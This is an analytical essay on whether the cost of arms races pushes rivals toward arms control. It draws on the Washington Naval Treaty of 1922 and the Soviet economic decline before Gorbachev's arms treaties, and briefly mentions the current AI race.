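# Economic exhaustion as a route to restraint, from naval and nuclear arms races to AI

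## How the cost of an arms race can push rivals to negotiate

An arms race is a peacetime competition in which two states or alliances build up weapons, each because the other is doing the same. Arms races are expensive, and rivals have sometimes agreed to stop when one or both could no longer pay, or no longer wanted to. Examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship fleets of the leading naval powers, and the arms treaties that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union, signed with the United States. It isn't obvious how much cost contributed to the agreements in either case.

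Suppose two countries own ten battleships each. One orders ten more, the other takes fright and does the same, and a few years later each has twenty. Neither has gained on the other, but both have paid for ten more ships. Had they agreed at the start to stay at ten, they would be about as safe and a good deal richer. A country that stayed at ten while its neighbour went to twenty would save money but lose its security, so both have a reason to agree to stop together.

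In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis says the fundamental postulate of arms control is that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy. This sounds obvious now, but he recalls that in the late 1950s an American who said so risked sounding soft on Communism. Despite these shared interests, rivals could waste enormous sums on weapons. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 nuclear warheads in 1955 to 18,000 in 1960 and 32,000 by 1967, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race*, it is hard to see why a much smaller and cheaper arsenal would not have deterred the Soviet Union. In *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, Coe and Dalton (2023) compare the world's military budgets with the estimated costs of its wars and conclude that arming costs more.

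Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) gives the classic definition of an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s does not fit this definition, since it apparently had nothing to do with what any other power was building. The distinction affects whether cost encourages negotiation, because a government that orders warships to keep its shipyards busy has little to gain from a rival's promise to order fewer.

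Arms limitation is an agreement between rivals to cap or cut weapons or the means of making them. Arms control is a wider term, which Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, applies to any agreement among states that regulates some part of their military capability, including the location and readiness of forces. Larsen also counts unilateral steps, but *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, and allows only that a state may cut first in the hope that its rival will match the cut.

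Economic exhaustion is the point at which a competitor cannot, or will not, keep paying for a race at its present pace. Cost pressure is any rise in the burden of racing, short of exhaustion, that makes stopping more attractive. Either can be a catalyst, the event or pressure that brings rivals to negotiate at a given time. A change of government or a frightening crisis can also be a catalyst, which is one reason a treaty signed during economic hardship is weak evidence that the hardship caused it.

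### Four kinds of shortage

People say that a country "ran out of money" when they mean rather different things.

A government is unable to pay for an arms race when it cannot raise more in taxes, borrow more or cut more from its other programmes. Chile came close to this point in its naval and military race with Argentina. Both countries neglected public works to buy guns and ships in Europe, and in August 1901, Huntington relates, Chile's president told the American minister that the burden was "abnormal and beyond her capacity".

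Far more often, a government has the money but would rather spend it on something else. Huntington gives the example of the Liberal government that took office in Britain in 1905 and, partly to save money, renewed efforts to reach an agreement with Germany on naval building. Such reluctance to spend can disappear quickly. In 1909 the British suspected that Germany was secretly building ahead of its announced programme, and they promptly authorised four extra Dreadnoughts, the new all-big-gun battleships. The suspicion proved wrong, but by then Britain was building the ships.

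A competitor with a sound long-run income may also have to stop because its lenders refuse the next loan. This can happen suddenly, since credit depends on lenders' expectations as well as the borrower's assets, but it doesn't affect competitors that pay out of current revenue. Historical accounts often don't distinguish a loss of credit from a plain inability to pay. Huntington, for example, attributes the Tsar's surprise call for the first Hague peace conference largely to the troubled state of Russian finances in 1898, which could mean an empty treasury, nervous creditors or both.

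A shortage of a physical input is a different kind of constraint, because more money cannot fix it quickly. In the mid-nineteenth century the Royal Navy was short of ship timber, while France normally had twice as much in its dockyards. The shortage led to neither restraint nor a prompt change of material. The French stopped laying down wooden battleships in 1856 and went over to iron, but in 1861 the Admiralty still asked Parliament for the largest timber purchase in its history. Britain then switched to ironclads in earnest and by 1866 had nineteen to France's thirteen. One case proves little, but it shows that a shortage of one material can leave an arms race unaffected once a substitute exists.

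### Four ways exhaustion can end a race

If rivals negotiate a limit, both cut or freeze their forces and both save money. But when only one side is exhausted, the other has a reason to refuse, since it can expect its rival to drop out without having to limit its own forces. Huntington's main condition is that rising costs lead to a negotiated end only when they fall about equally on the participants, because a state that can easily bear the burden normally rejects a weaker one's request to stop. Argentina and Chile signed in 1902, when both were badly strained. Germany was not under such strain in 1899, and its delegate at The Hague assured the conference that the German people were growing richer every year.

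Huntington's condition is a little too strict, I would say if this were a matter of taste, but his own essay supplies the reason.

A power that is ahead in an arms race may want a treaty that gets its rival to accept the lead it has already paid for, so that it can slow its own buildup. The rival can see this motive, which makes agreement harder. Between 1905 and 1912, nearly all the proposals for an Anglo-German naval agreement came from London, and the Germans read them as an attempt to halt the competition when Britain's superiority was greatest.

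Unilateral retrenchment means cutting one's own effort without a matching cut from the rival. France did this in the mid-1860s, when it gave up any serious attempt to overturn Britain's three-to-two naval advantage after twenty-five years of intermittent rivalry. No treaty followed, and Britain did not need one. Collapse is more drastic. A competitor's finances or its whole political order fail, and the race stops because the survivor has no one left to compete with. This may save the survivor a great deal of money, but it places no binding limits on anyone, and a successor state can start the race again.

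The cost of an arms race can also lead a state to start a war before its money runs out. Huntington thought that the costs and tensions of a long build-up could come to seem worse than the costs and risks of fighting. Chile's president put the choice bluntly in 1901, when he said the hour had come "to either make use of her armaments or reduce them". *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012) develops this idea into a general explanation of war, arguing that peace is sometimes so expensive that it leaves both sides worse off in expectation than a war would. On this view, cost pressure is dangerous as well as useful, and the same budget figures could precede a treaty or an attack.

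A country may also put this economic pressure on its rival deliberately. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1967) gives the example of a man who buys a hundred-dollar bulletproof vest because his enemy has bought a five-cent bullet. The vest is worth the money if he values his life, but the bullet is also a good purchase, even if it never hits anything, because it made him spend a hundred dollars. Schelling, following the economist Frederic Scherer, calls an arms race fought this way a "game of economic ruin". Scherer doubted that the United States should play it against the Soviet Union. Schelling adds that a government can pass the cost on to its population, so the rival who imposed it gains less than it hoped. He also points out that war may be an alternative to progressive ruin, and that one side may use the threat of ruin to extort concessions.

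When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors added a rough classification of his thirteen arms races by how they ended. Five ended in war, three ended in arms control, four petered out, and the Soviet-American race was still running. The races that ended in war lasted about five years on average, compared with about ten for those that ended in agreement and twenty for those that petered out. The editors did not sort the races by cost, and with so few cases the averages are weak evidence. Still, five years is a short time for a large economy to exhaust itself, which suggests that many wars begin before exhaustion can push rivals to negotiate.

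### Saving money as an aim of arms control

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the standard list of arms control's purposes in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In Larsen's summary, these are to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, and reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Hedley Bull, another founder of the field, also wanted to release resources that states would otherwise squander on armaments. Most analysts, however, have put preventing war first. The aims can also conflict. For example, two states might agree to build more of a weapon that is hard to destroy in a surprise attack, because it makes both less tempted to strike first. In his abstract for *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling acknowledges that arms control may not even reduce the level of armament, by some measures.

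Nuclear treaties mostly did not save money, according to Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, in Arms Control Wonk's *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (2018). His exception is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. He writes that the other treaties usually set off spending sprees, partly to win over the United States Senate and partly to exploit or counter loopholes in the deals. Krepon supports arms control, so he is conceding a point against his own position. Whether governments negotiated to save money and whether they actually saved any therefore need separate evidence.

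Governments also negotiate to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists this as a regular aim of negotiators, alongside disarmament and stability, and they may seek terms that restrict the rival more than themselves. Claiming that they can no longer afford the race can help them get such terms. The rival then has to judge whether the government is really in financial difficulty or wants a pause before competing again.

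### More weapons or newer ones

Whether costs build towards a breaking point may depend on the kind of race. Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which each side acquires more of the weapons it already has, from qualitative races, in which each side replaces its weapons with new and more effective kinds. Most races contain some of both. The Franco-German competition in army size between 1871 and 1914 was mainly quantitative. The Anglo-French naval race became strongly qualitative as ships moved from sail to steam and from wood to iron.

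In a quantitative arms race, the issue is how much to arm. Every increase takes money and people from civilian life, and the share taken keeps growing. To justify the sacrifice, governments stir up public hostility towards the enemy, which they then find hard to calm. Huntington compares the contest to a marathon of unknown length, which can end only when one or both runners are exhausted or when the one about to fall behind pulls out a gun. He argues that public opinion in one country will eventually demand an end to the race, by negotiation or by war.

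In a qualitative arms race, the main question is how soon to introduce a new weapon. That weapon competes for funds mainly with the old one, so total spending need not rise. Huntington cites British naval spending, which fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867 while ironclads replaced wooden ships, and again from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09 as the Dreadnought came in. American military budgets also dropped at first as nuclear weapons spread through the forces between 1953 and 1956. These cases are few, and a navy's budget can fall for reasons unrelated to ship design. Huntington also allows a large exception when a state keeps its old forces alongside the new ones, which raises costs, and he gives nuclear and non-nuclear weapons as an example.

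A qualitative arms race resembles a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. Huntington expects rapid innovation to keep the two sides roughly level, which he thinks makes war less likely but also leaves no clear loser. He concludes that quantitative races are more likely to reach a definite end, whether in war, an arms agreement or victory for one side. Short summaries of his argument tend to mention war but leave out the agreement. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, for instance, accurately reports his view that costly quantitative races push states towards a violent escape. But he says in the same essay that rising costs may also strengthen efforts to negotiate, and that saving money was undoubtedly the most powerful motive for arms limitation before weapons made utter annihilation possible.

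His advice to negotiators follows from the same distinction. Governments can count and limit weapons more easily than they can control scientific discovery, so successful agreements generally limit quantities, cover a narrow range of arms and form part of a wider political settlement. Such agreements also tend to push competition into whatever they leave out. A state that stops building battleships may spend the money on aircraft carriers, and its total savings will then be smaller than what the battleships would have cost.

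The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, where companies are spending vast sums in what governments describe as a race between the United States and China. In Huntington's terms, the race is both qualitative and quantitative, since the competitors want better models and also more chips and data centres. Because private companies and their investors carry much of the cost, the money could run short even if neither government decides to stop.

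## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

Britain, Japan and the United States fought on the same side in the First World War, but within two years of the armistice all three were building or planning battleships with one another in mind. In February 1922 they signed a treaty to stop. This race is the standard example of an arms race that ended because it cost too much. That explanation is roughly right for Japan and partly right for Britain, but the British and Japanese governments knew that the United States could have carried on.

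### Three building programmes

The American programme came first. German submarines were killing Americans at sea and the British blockade was obstructing American trade, so in August 1916 President Woodrow Wilson signed a Naval Act that provided for ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Beiriger (2017), in *Building a Navy 'Second to None'*, puts the Senate's plan at about $317 million for the first year and another $488 million over the next two, a sum that also covered smaller ships, shipyards and sailors. In April 1917 the United States entered the war and needed destroyers to hunt submarines, so it put off most of the big ships. By November 1921 it had finished one of the sixteen battleships and battlecruisers.

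Since 1907, Japan's navy had wanted an "eight-eight fleet" of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers, and the American programme helped persuade the government to approve it. The Directory and Chronicle (1921), a commercial yearbook for East Asia, puts special naval spending at 863 million yen over the years to 1927, or about £86 million at ten yen to the pound. According to Hansard (1921), the record of British parliamentary debates, Japan still had seven battleships and eight battlecruisers to complete in January 1921 and was building only five of them.

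Britain first tried to stop on its own. It ended capital-ship building at the armistice and cancelled three sister ships of the battlecruiser *Hood*, hoping the Americans would follow, but they did not. John Maurer, a historian at the US Naval War College, tells the story in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994). The prime minister, David Lloyd George, sought a naval agreement at the Paris peace conference in 1919 and again through a special ambassador to Washington, but failed both times. In the winter of 1920–21 his government reluctantly decided that it would have to compete, and in autumn 1921 it ordered four battlecruisers of about 43,000 tons each. The navy minister later put their price at £30 million, plus roughly £500,000 a year to keep each one in service (Hansard 1926).

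More ships would have followed. In 1919 Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at the Battle of Jutland, proposed a Pacific fleet of sixteen capital ships to match Japan's that would cost £14 million a year to run.

### What each treasury could bear

The war had raised Britain's national debt from £706 million in 1913–14 to £7,481 million in 1918–19, or from about 26 per cent of GDP to 128 per cent, according to the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. In the early 1920s the interest came to more than £300 million a year, while the whole navy cost about £82 million. The economy also slumped, and unemployment among insured workers rose from less than 1 per cent in May 1920 to 23 per cent a year later.

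In August 1919 the Cabinet had already told the armed services to plan on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. This Ten Year Rule, as historians call it, gave the Treasury a standing argument against new ships. In 1921 the government set up a committee under Sir Eric Geddes, a former navy minister, to find cuts in every department. It concluded that the navy could save £21 million even without a treaty. The Admiralty's spokesman disputed most of this in the Commons (Hansard, 1922), though he conceded savings of nearly £3 million. A third of the committee's sum depended on a supposed surplus of 35,000 officers and men, which he dismissed as imaginary.

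Britain could still have paid for the four battlecruisers. The Admiralty's draft budget of July 1921 included £11.75 million for their first full year, and cuts elsewhere kept the total slightly below the previous year's. Ministers were more worried about the years after that, and about whom they would be racing. In The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Maurer quotes Lloyd George telling colleagues in December 1920 that a decision to compete with the United States would be the biggest since 1914, and possibly bigger than the one made then. Lloyd George also feared that the Americans would retaliate by demanding harsh terms for repaying Britain's war debt. Although he had once said he would pawn his shirt rather than let America dominate the seas, he doubted that Britain could win the race.

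Japan was under more strain. In January 1921 Hamaguchi Osachi, a leading opposition politician, complained in the Diet, Japan's parliament, that armaments were taking 760 million yen of a 1,560 million yen budget, more than the government raised in taxes. That figure included the army. The navy's budget was about 484 million yen, a little under a third of the total, up from 85 million in 1915. Wartime inflation accounts for some of the rise, but far from all of it. The Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) reported that the Diet passed the budget in March without a division in either house.

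Japan had come out of the war as a creditor, with about 1,500 million yen owed to it abroad at the end of 1919. By 1921 its economy was shrinking and its balance of payments had worsened. Its government hoped to borrow from Wall Street, which made an arms race against the United States awkward.

The navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, had promoted the eight-eight fleet, but he was among the first to see that Japan would never complete it. He told a Diet budget committee in February 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". According to the historian Sadao Asada, in the volume by Goldstein and Maurer, the world war had persuaded Kato that modern wars are contests between whole economies. Kato concluded that no fleet would be big enough without the industry to support it, so Japan should keep a peacetime navy in proportion to its wealth and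 use diplomacy to avoid war with America.

His vice-admiral, Kato Kanji, who was no relation, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that America could manage with a modest fleet in peacetime because it could turn its factories over to warships as soon as fighting began. Japan could not do the same, so it needed a large fleet ready on the first day, to win before American industry got going. The argument is plausible, and it means that being poorer than a rival can be a reason to arm as well as a reason to stop. No one can tell from a government's accounts which of these its admirals believe.

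The United States had the money to finish its 1916 naval programme. Its economic output had overtaken that of the entire British Empire in about 1916, and Warren Harding, who became president in March 1921, wanted the programme completed. Congress was less keen. William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, introduced a resolution calling on the president to invite Britain and Japan to talks on cutting naval spending, and both houses backed it overwhelmingly. Others argued that the money would do more good at home, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

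Congress was still funding the naval building programme, however. The Waikato Times (1921) reported that in February 1921 the House voted money for the programme and defeated an amendment that would have withheld it until Harding called a conference. The House saved money on sailors rather than ships. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, but that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

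Huntington's condition of roughly equal burdens did not hold here, at least relative to national income. It holds only if "burden" means what voters will tolerate.

### The bargain

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes (1921) both gave cost as a reason to disarm. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, warned that otherwise the race would continue "so long as ability to continue lasts". The delegates expected generalities, but Hughes proposed that nobody should build a capital ship for at least ten years, and then named the ships that each of the three navies should destroy.

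| | New ships to scrap or cancel | Older ships to scrap | Tonnage given up | Capital ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 10 |

Japan was also to abandon eight ships it had planned but not started. These and the seven new ships on the list were all that remained of the eight-eight programme.

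The American offer was generous in one sense. The United States had spent more than $330 million on the fifteen new ships, some of which were over 80 per cent complete, whereas Britain had spent about £2 million on its four. But the United States could not recover that money even if the yards finished the ships. Hughes was giving up a future lead at sea and saving the Treasury the cost of completing them.

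Once the navies began replacing their old ships, Britain and the United States could each have up to 500,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. The British accepted the outline quickly, but the Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Japanese planners believed that the American fleet needed an advantage of at least three to two to cross the Pacific and win. The Americans would have that margin if Japan were limited to 60 per cent, but would fall just short of it at 70. American planners had made much the same calculation, which is why they insisted on 60.

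Kato Tomosaburo accepted the ratio but asked for limits on Pacific fortifications in return. Under Article XIX of the treaty, Britain, Japan and the United States agreed not to further fortify their island possessions in much of the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. Without strong bases there, an American fleet would arrive far from its fuel and repair yards, which restored much of the security Japan had lost by accepting less tonnage. Hughes could make this concession because he thought, correctly in Maurer's view, that Congress would never pay for the bases in peacetime. American reluctance to spend therefore helped settle the ratio as well as bring about the conference.

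Japan also won the right to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had put on the scrapping list. In return, the United States completed two more ships and Britain was allowed to build two. The final tonnage limits rose slightly. The treaty text on ibiblio lists 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

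Hughes had also proposed ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the treaty set none. It limited individual cruisers to 10,000 tons and their guns to eight inches, and left each navy free to build as many as it liked.

### What the treaty saved

In March 1922 the Admiralty's spokesman told the Commons that the conference had allowed savings of more than £15.2 million in the coming year. Over £11 million of this came from dropping the four battlecruisers, for which the draft budget had set aside £11.81 million. The two smaller battleships that replaced them would cost only £721,000 that year, since work on them would not begin until 1923. Scrapping twelve more old ships freed 2,700 men and saved £250,000. The remaining £3.9 million or so came from smaller crews, less fuel and delayed work on ammunition. The treaty did not require these last cuts, but the Admiralty thought the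 world had become calm enough to risk them.

Most of the £15.2 million was therefore money that Britain had planned to spend and now would not. Its provision for capital ships fell by only about £1.25 million from the year before. It still seems fair to call the rest a saving, because Britain had actually ordered the ships. Scrapping old ships saved much less. Britain got rid of twenty under the treaty, none of them in full commission, and those in reserve had cost only about £100,000 a year each.

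According to The Spectator, Lord Lee, the navy minister, warned that the cuts involved serious risks and said the Admiralty accepted them because it believed no great war would come for many years. The Ten Year Rule rested on the same assumption, which the treaty made more plausible.

Japan saved proportionally more. Its first naval estimates after the treaty cut construction and maintenance by about £14 million, according to a news cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The navy took nearly a third of Japanese national spending in 1921 and, by the Admiralty's reckoning in Hansard (1925), about 15 per cent in 1924–25. The later figure excludes a war fund financed by loans, so the true fall was probably smaller, though still large. Krepon's complaint that nuclear treaties set off spending sprees does not apply to the first years of the Washington treaty.

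### Explanations other than cost

American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. In late November 1921, a bureau under Herbert Yardley decrypted a message from Tokyo that allowed Kato to fall back to 60 per cent if he had to, so Hughes could hold out for that figure. Yardley made the episode famous in a 1931 memoir. The decrypted message explains well why Japan got 60 per cent instead of 65, but not why Tokyo was ready to fall back at all. In Asada's account, Kato decided at the opening session, before that telegram was sent, that Japan had no choice but to accept Hughes's plan.

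Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan was due for renewal in 1921. The Americans disliked it, and so did the Canadians, who did not want to be caught between Britain and the United States. Britain wanted to please them without insulting Japan. At the Washington conference, Britain, Japan, the United States and France signed the Four-Power Treaty, which replaced the alliance with a promise to respect one another's Pacific islands. Erik Goldstein, in the same volume as Asada, writes that three events together made Britain reconsider its position: the approaching expiry of the alliance, the arrival of a new American president, and the first postwar conference of the Empire's leaders.

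These catalysts explain the timing better than the debt does, since Britain owed just as much in 1919, when its naval talks with the Americans failed. But in 1919 the slump had not arrived, and the British government had not yet decided to build new warships. Cost pressure therefore rose sharply between the failed talks and the successful ones, so diplomacy alone cannot explain the success.

The wish for parity mattered as well. Wilson had wanted a fleet at least equal to Britain's, and the treaty gave his successor one. For Britain, equality with the United States was better than the third place it could expect if the American and Japanese programmes went ahead. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, argues that the naval treaties let Britain give up its supremacy gracefully while appearing to concede only parity. This seems right,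 but two countries can also reach parity by building up, and money is the obvious explanation for why these two chose the cheaper way of scrapping ships.

Public opinion is harder to separate from cost because much of it was about cost. Borah's supporters wanted lower naval spending as well as peace. In Britain the newspaper owner Lord Rothermere campaigned against "squandermania" and said the country was choosing between solvency and downfall. Hughes exploited this mood by announcing his plan in public, so that any government that refused would have to explain itself to its own taxpayers. The memory of the war dead also influenced public opinion, apart from any concern about spending.

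Gamble (1993) raises a more serious challenge in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, arguing that most historians attribute Britain's decision to economic weakness and pay too little attention to the Cabinet's loss of faith in the battleship. The big ships had disappointed at Jutland in 1916, submarines had nearly starved Britain, and aircraft were improving. Lloyd George himself thought the capital ship was obsolete. If Gamble is right, Lloyd George was refusing to buy ships he no longer valued, which is different from being unable to afford them. Yet Britain insisted on two new battleships, and it did not drop the four battlecruisers until Hughes offered to stop American building. Doubt and cost probably worked together, because a minister who is unsure that a weapon works will balk at a price he might otherwise have paid.

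The treaty may also have been unnecessary. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz argued that none of the three countries would have kept spending on battleships anyway, given the opposition at home. Maurer disagrees, pointing to the failed talks of 1919 and the British decision to build. Maurer has the better case for the short run, since by November 1921 America and Japan had ships on the slipways, Britain had placed orders, and the House of Representatives had voted the money. Berkowitz is more persuasive about the later 1920s, since Kato Tomosaburo himself regarded the full eight-eight fleet as a paper plan. Without a treaty, the race would probably have continued for a few more expensive years and then slowed, with Japan giving up first.

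### Cruisers, Geneva and London

The competition moved to the ships the treaty had left unlimited. By 1923 the Japanese navy expected the Americans to call another conference to stop a race in cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The new race was much cheaper. Japan's naval estimates were 227 million yen in 1925–26, less than half the 1921 figure, though the government proposed an increase to 239 million for the following year, according to Hansard (1925).

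President Calvin Coolidge called the expected conference at Geneva in 1927, and it failed. Britain wanted many smaller cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the Americans preferred fewer, bigger ones with eight-inch guns, and the two could not agree on what parity between such different fleets would mean. Hall calls the aftermath the lowest point in relations between the two countries. The failure fits the cost explanation, because cruisers were affordable and the American economy was booming. But the technical dispute might have caused the talks to fail even in a slump.

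Three years later the same powers succeeded. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 set ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, Japan and the United States. It also extended the pause in capital-ship building to the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Britain sent out the invitations in early October 1929, before the Wall Street crash, so the Great Depression did not start the negotiations. The delegates also finished their work before the worst of the slump, though hard times made the treaty more welcome to finance ministers.

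Japan's prime minister was now Hamaguchi, who had complained about the arms budget in 1921. He had come to office promising to cut spending, and he accepted terms that the Naval General Staff opposed. The officers and their political allies accused him of usurping the emperor's right to command the forces. Public opinion was behind him, and he got the treaty through. Japan ratified it on 2 October 1930, according to the National Diet Library. A nationalist shot him the following month, and he died in 1931.

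Naval opposition to the limits began at the Washington conference. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Kato Kanji wept and shouted that, as far as he was concerned, war with America started now. The spending cuts also caused resentment among officers, who saw their careers shrink. The Naval Academy's intake in 1922 was less than a fifth of the previous year's. Three of the young men involved in the assassination of a prime minister in May 1932 came from the classes that the cuts had hit hardest. Kato Tomosaburo might have held the navy to the limits, but he died in August 1923. By then the General Staff, under Kato Kanji's influence, had rewritten Japan's defence policy to describe a clash with the United States as inevitable.

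The Depression made matters worse. Ernest May, in his foreword to the volume by Goldstein and Maurer, compares the North American economy to a battery that powered the international arrangements of the 1920s, and says they disintegrated when it ran dry. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. *The Method and Main Points of Enlightening Public Opinion* (1934) records the line the Japanese government adopted that October to persuade the public that every country had a national right to sufficient forces. Two months later Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

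Japan was still much poorer than the United States, and some of its leaders still said so. Takahashi Korekiyo, who as prime minister in 1922 had welcomed the treaty for the surplus it would leave, was finance minister again. He announced that he would resist higher naval spending even if Japan abandoned the limits. In February 1936 rebel soldiers broke into his house and killed him in his bed. The limits expired at the end of that year, and Japan secretly began building the *Yamato* and her sister ship, which were the most powerful battleships in the world when they joined the fleet.

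## Soviet economic decline and Gorbachev's arms treaties

Between 1987 and 1991 the Soviet Union signed three major arms treaties with the United States and its allies. It also cut its army by half a million men without asking for a matching cut. The usual explanation, that a country in deep economic trouble could no longer afford the Cold War, is mostly right but doesn't account for the timing. Soviet growth began to slow around 1960, and by 1965 the prime minister was discussing the causes in public, yet military spending kept rising until 1988.

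### A slowdown that began in the 1960s

In the late 1950s the Soviet economy was growing so fast that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned Congress that it could come dangerously close to America's by 1970. The alarm soon faded. In *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), the political scientist Marc Trachtenberg cites a CIA estimate that growth fell from about 6.5 per cent a year in the late 1950s to 4.5 per cent in the early 1960s. Growth averaged about 2.7 per cent in the 1970s. Under Gorbachev, a good harvest raised growth to 4.1 per cent in 1986, but it never got much above 2 per cent over the next three years.

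American and Soviet economists largely agreed that growth slowed because the Soviet Union had relied on adding workers and machines, and by the 1960s had used up the easy opportunities to do so. It raised investment from about 23 per cent of output in the late 1950s to 27 per cent by 1969, but growth still fell. According to figures from the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, which Trachtenberg reproduces, productivity (the output from a given quantity of labour and capital) rose by 2.8 per cent a year in the 1950s, 0.8 per cent in the 1960s and 0.1 per cent in the 1970s, then fell slightly between 1980 and 1987. The obvious remedy was to introduce markets, but nobody in the party could predict what further changes that would bring.

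Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that growth of 2 per cent was close to stagnation for a Soviet-type economy, because so many goods were shoddy and soon needed replacing, and some were useless from the start. The Soviet Union was also falling behind the United States. On the CIA's figures, which were probably too generous, Soviet output peaked at 57 per cent of American output in 1970. Over the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster. Britain's growth had lagged Germany's by only 0.8 points a year before 1914, and that was enough to alarm British politicians.

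Some critics later said the CIA had overstated the size of the Soviet economy by a factor of three or four. Trachtenberg finds the evidence for this weak, since a country that poor could hardly have built such large armed forces.

The technology gap was widening too. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made nearly 8.7 million. Soviet officers were fairly confident in their existing weapons, but they worried about the next generation, which would depend on microelectronics. Spending more on research was not an easy solution, because by Gorbachev's account the military already took 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles that the country spent on science.

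For a while, oil exports made up for some of this. Prices soared in the 1970s, and the revenue helped pay for Western grain and machinery. In 1986 the price roughly halved. By Brooks and Wohlforth's figures, the Soviet Union still had a small surplus in convertible currency that year, but ran a deficit of $2.3 billion in 1987. The oil crash came far too late to have caused the economic slowdown, but made it harder to manage. Supplying Eastern Europe with cheap energy was a further drain, because the Soviet Union received goods in return that it could not have sold elsewhere.

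### How heavy was the defence burden?

Estimates of the Soviet defence burden in the early 1980s mostly run from 15 to 20 per cent of GDP. The CIA's figure for 1980 was 15 per cent. The economist Clifford Gaddy estimated 20 per cent, based on the defence sector's share of the workforce, and Gorbachev used the same number. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, said it was under 12 per cent, but later said it might have been 15.

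Politics explains some of the spread in the estimates, since Baklanov was defending his budget and Gorbachev wanted to cut it. The rest comes from measurement. The published defence budget covered only a fraction of the real spending, and state-set prices were a poor guide to what a tank cost to make. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate in roubles because it decided that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought, not because it had found more tanks. The defence share also depends on the size of the economy. If true output was a quarter below the CIA's estimate, the same forces would have taken 20 per cent of it instead of 15.

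Whichever figure is right, the burden was very high for a country at peace. Brooks and Wohlforth put it at at least four times the American level and say it was rising in the early and middle 1980s, though the ratio was probably nearer three after Reagan's military build-up.

The defence burden probably did not cause the Soviet slowdown. Figures available to the CIA in 1970 showed that the burden fell from about 15 per cent of output during the Korean War to about 9 per cent in the 1960s. The economy had grown fastest when the burden was heaviest, and one analyst called the idea that defence was to blame a "bugaboo". Slow growth did make the burden harder to carry, because every extra rouble for the army now had to come from consumers or investment.

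### What Soviet leaders knew, and when

Trachtenberg shows that Soviet leaders knew how bad things were, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, went through nearly all the defects of the planning system in a speech. The Academy of Sciences sent him a critical report in 1968. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, discussed the problems at length before the Central Committee in 1972 and 1973. After the 1972 speech, a prominent industrialist remarked in a crowd of committee members that "the speeches get nicer and nicer, while things get worse and worse", and nobody turned round.

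Brooks and Wohlforth place the decisive turn later. They see a break in the mid-1970s but argue that leaders needed several years of bad figures to be sure the trend was permanent, so serious worry began at the start of the 1980s. This fits the transcripts of the Politburo, the small committee that ran the party and so the country, which contain many anxious remarks about Soviet relative power from 1980 onwards.

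Trachtenberg (2014), *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, replies that the break came earlier, as even Brooks and Wohlforth's own graphs show. If economic decline encourages restraint, there should be signs of restraint under Brezhnev, and Trachtenberg finds some. Soviet military spending grew by about 2.5 per cent a year in the 1970s, slightly slower than the economy, though many Western commentators at the time saw a reckless build-up. In October 1982 Brezhnev called his commanders together to lecture them about keeping costs down.

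In December 1981, the independent trade union Solidarity was threatening Communist rule in Poland. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Politburo that Soviet troops would stay out "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity", partly because Western sanctions would hurt the Soviet economy. The historian Mark Kramer, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, had argued that leaders before Gorbachev saw the decline clearly and would still never have considered his reforms. Trachtenberg thinks the Polish evidence undermines this argument. It does so only in part, because the Polish government imposed martial law three days after Andropov spoke, so Moscow's decision to stay out was never tested. Declining to invade a neighbour is also a less demanding kind of restraint than destroying one's own missiles. Under Brezhnev, economic strain seems to have slowed the growth of the armed forces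 and made Moscow more cautious abroad, but it did not make the forces smaller.

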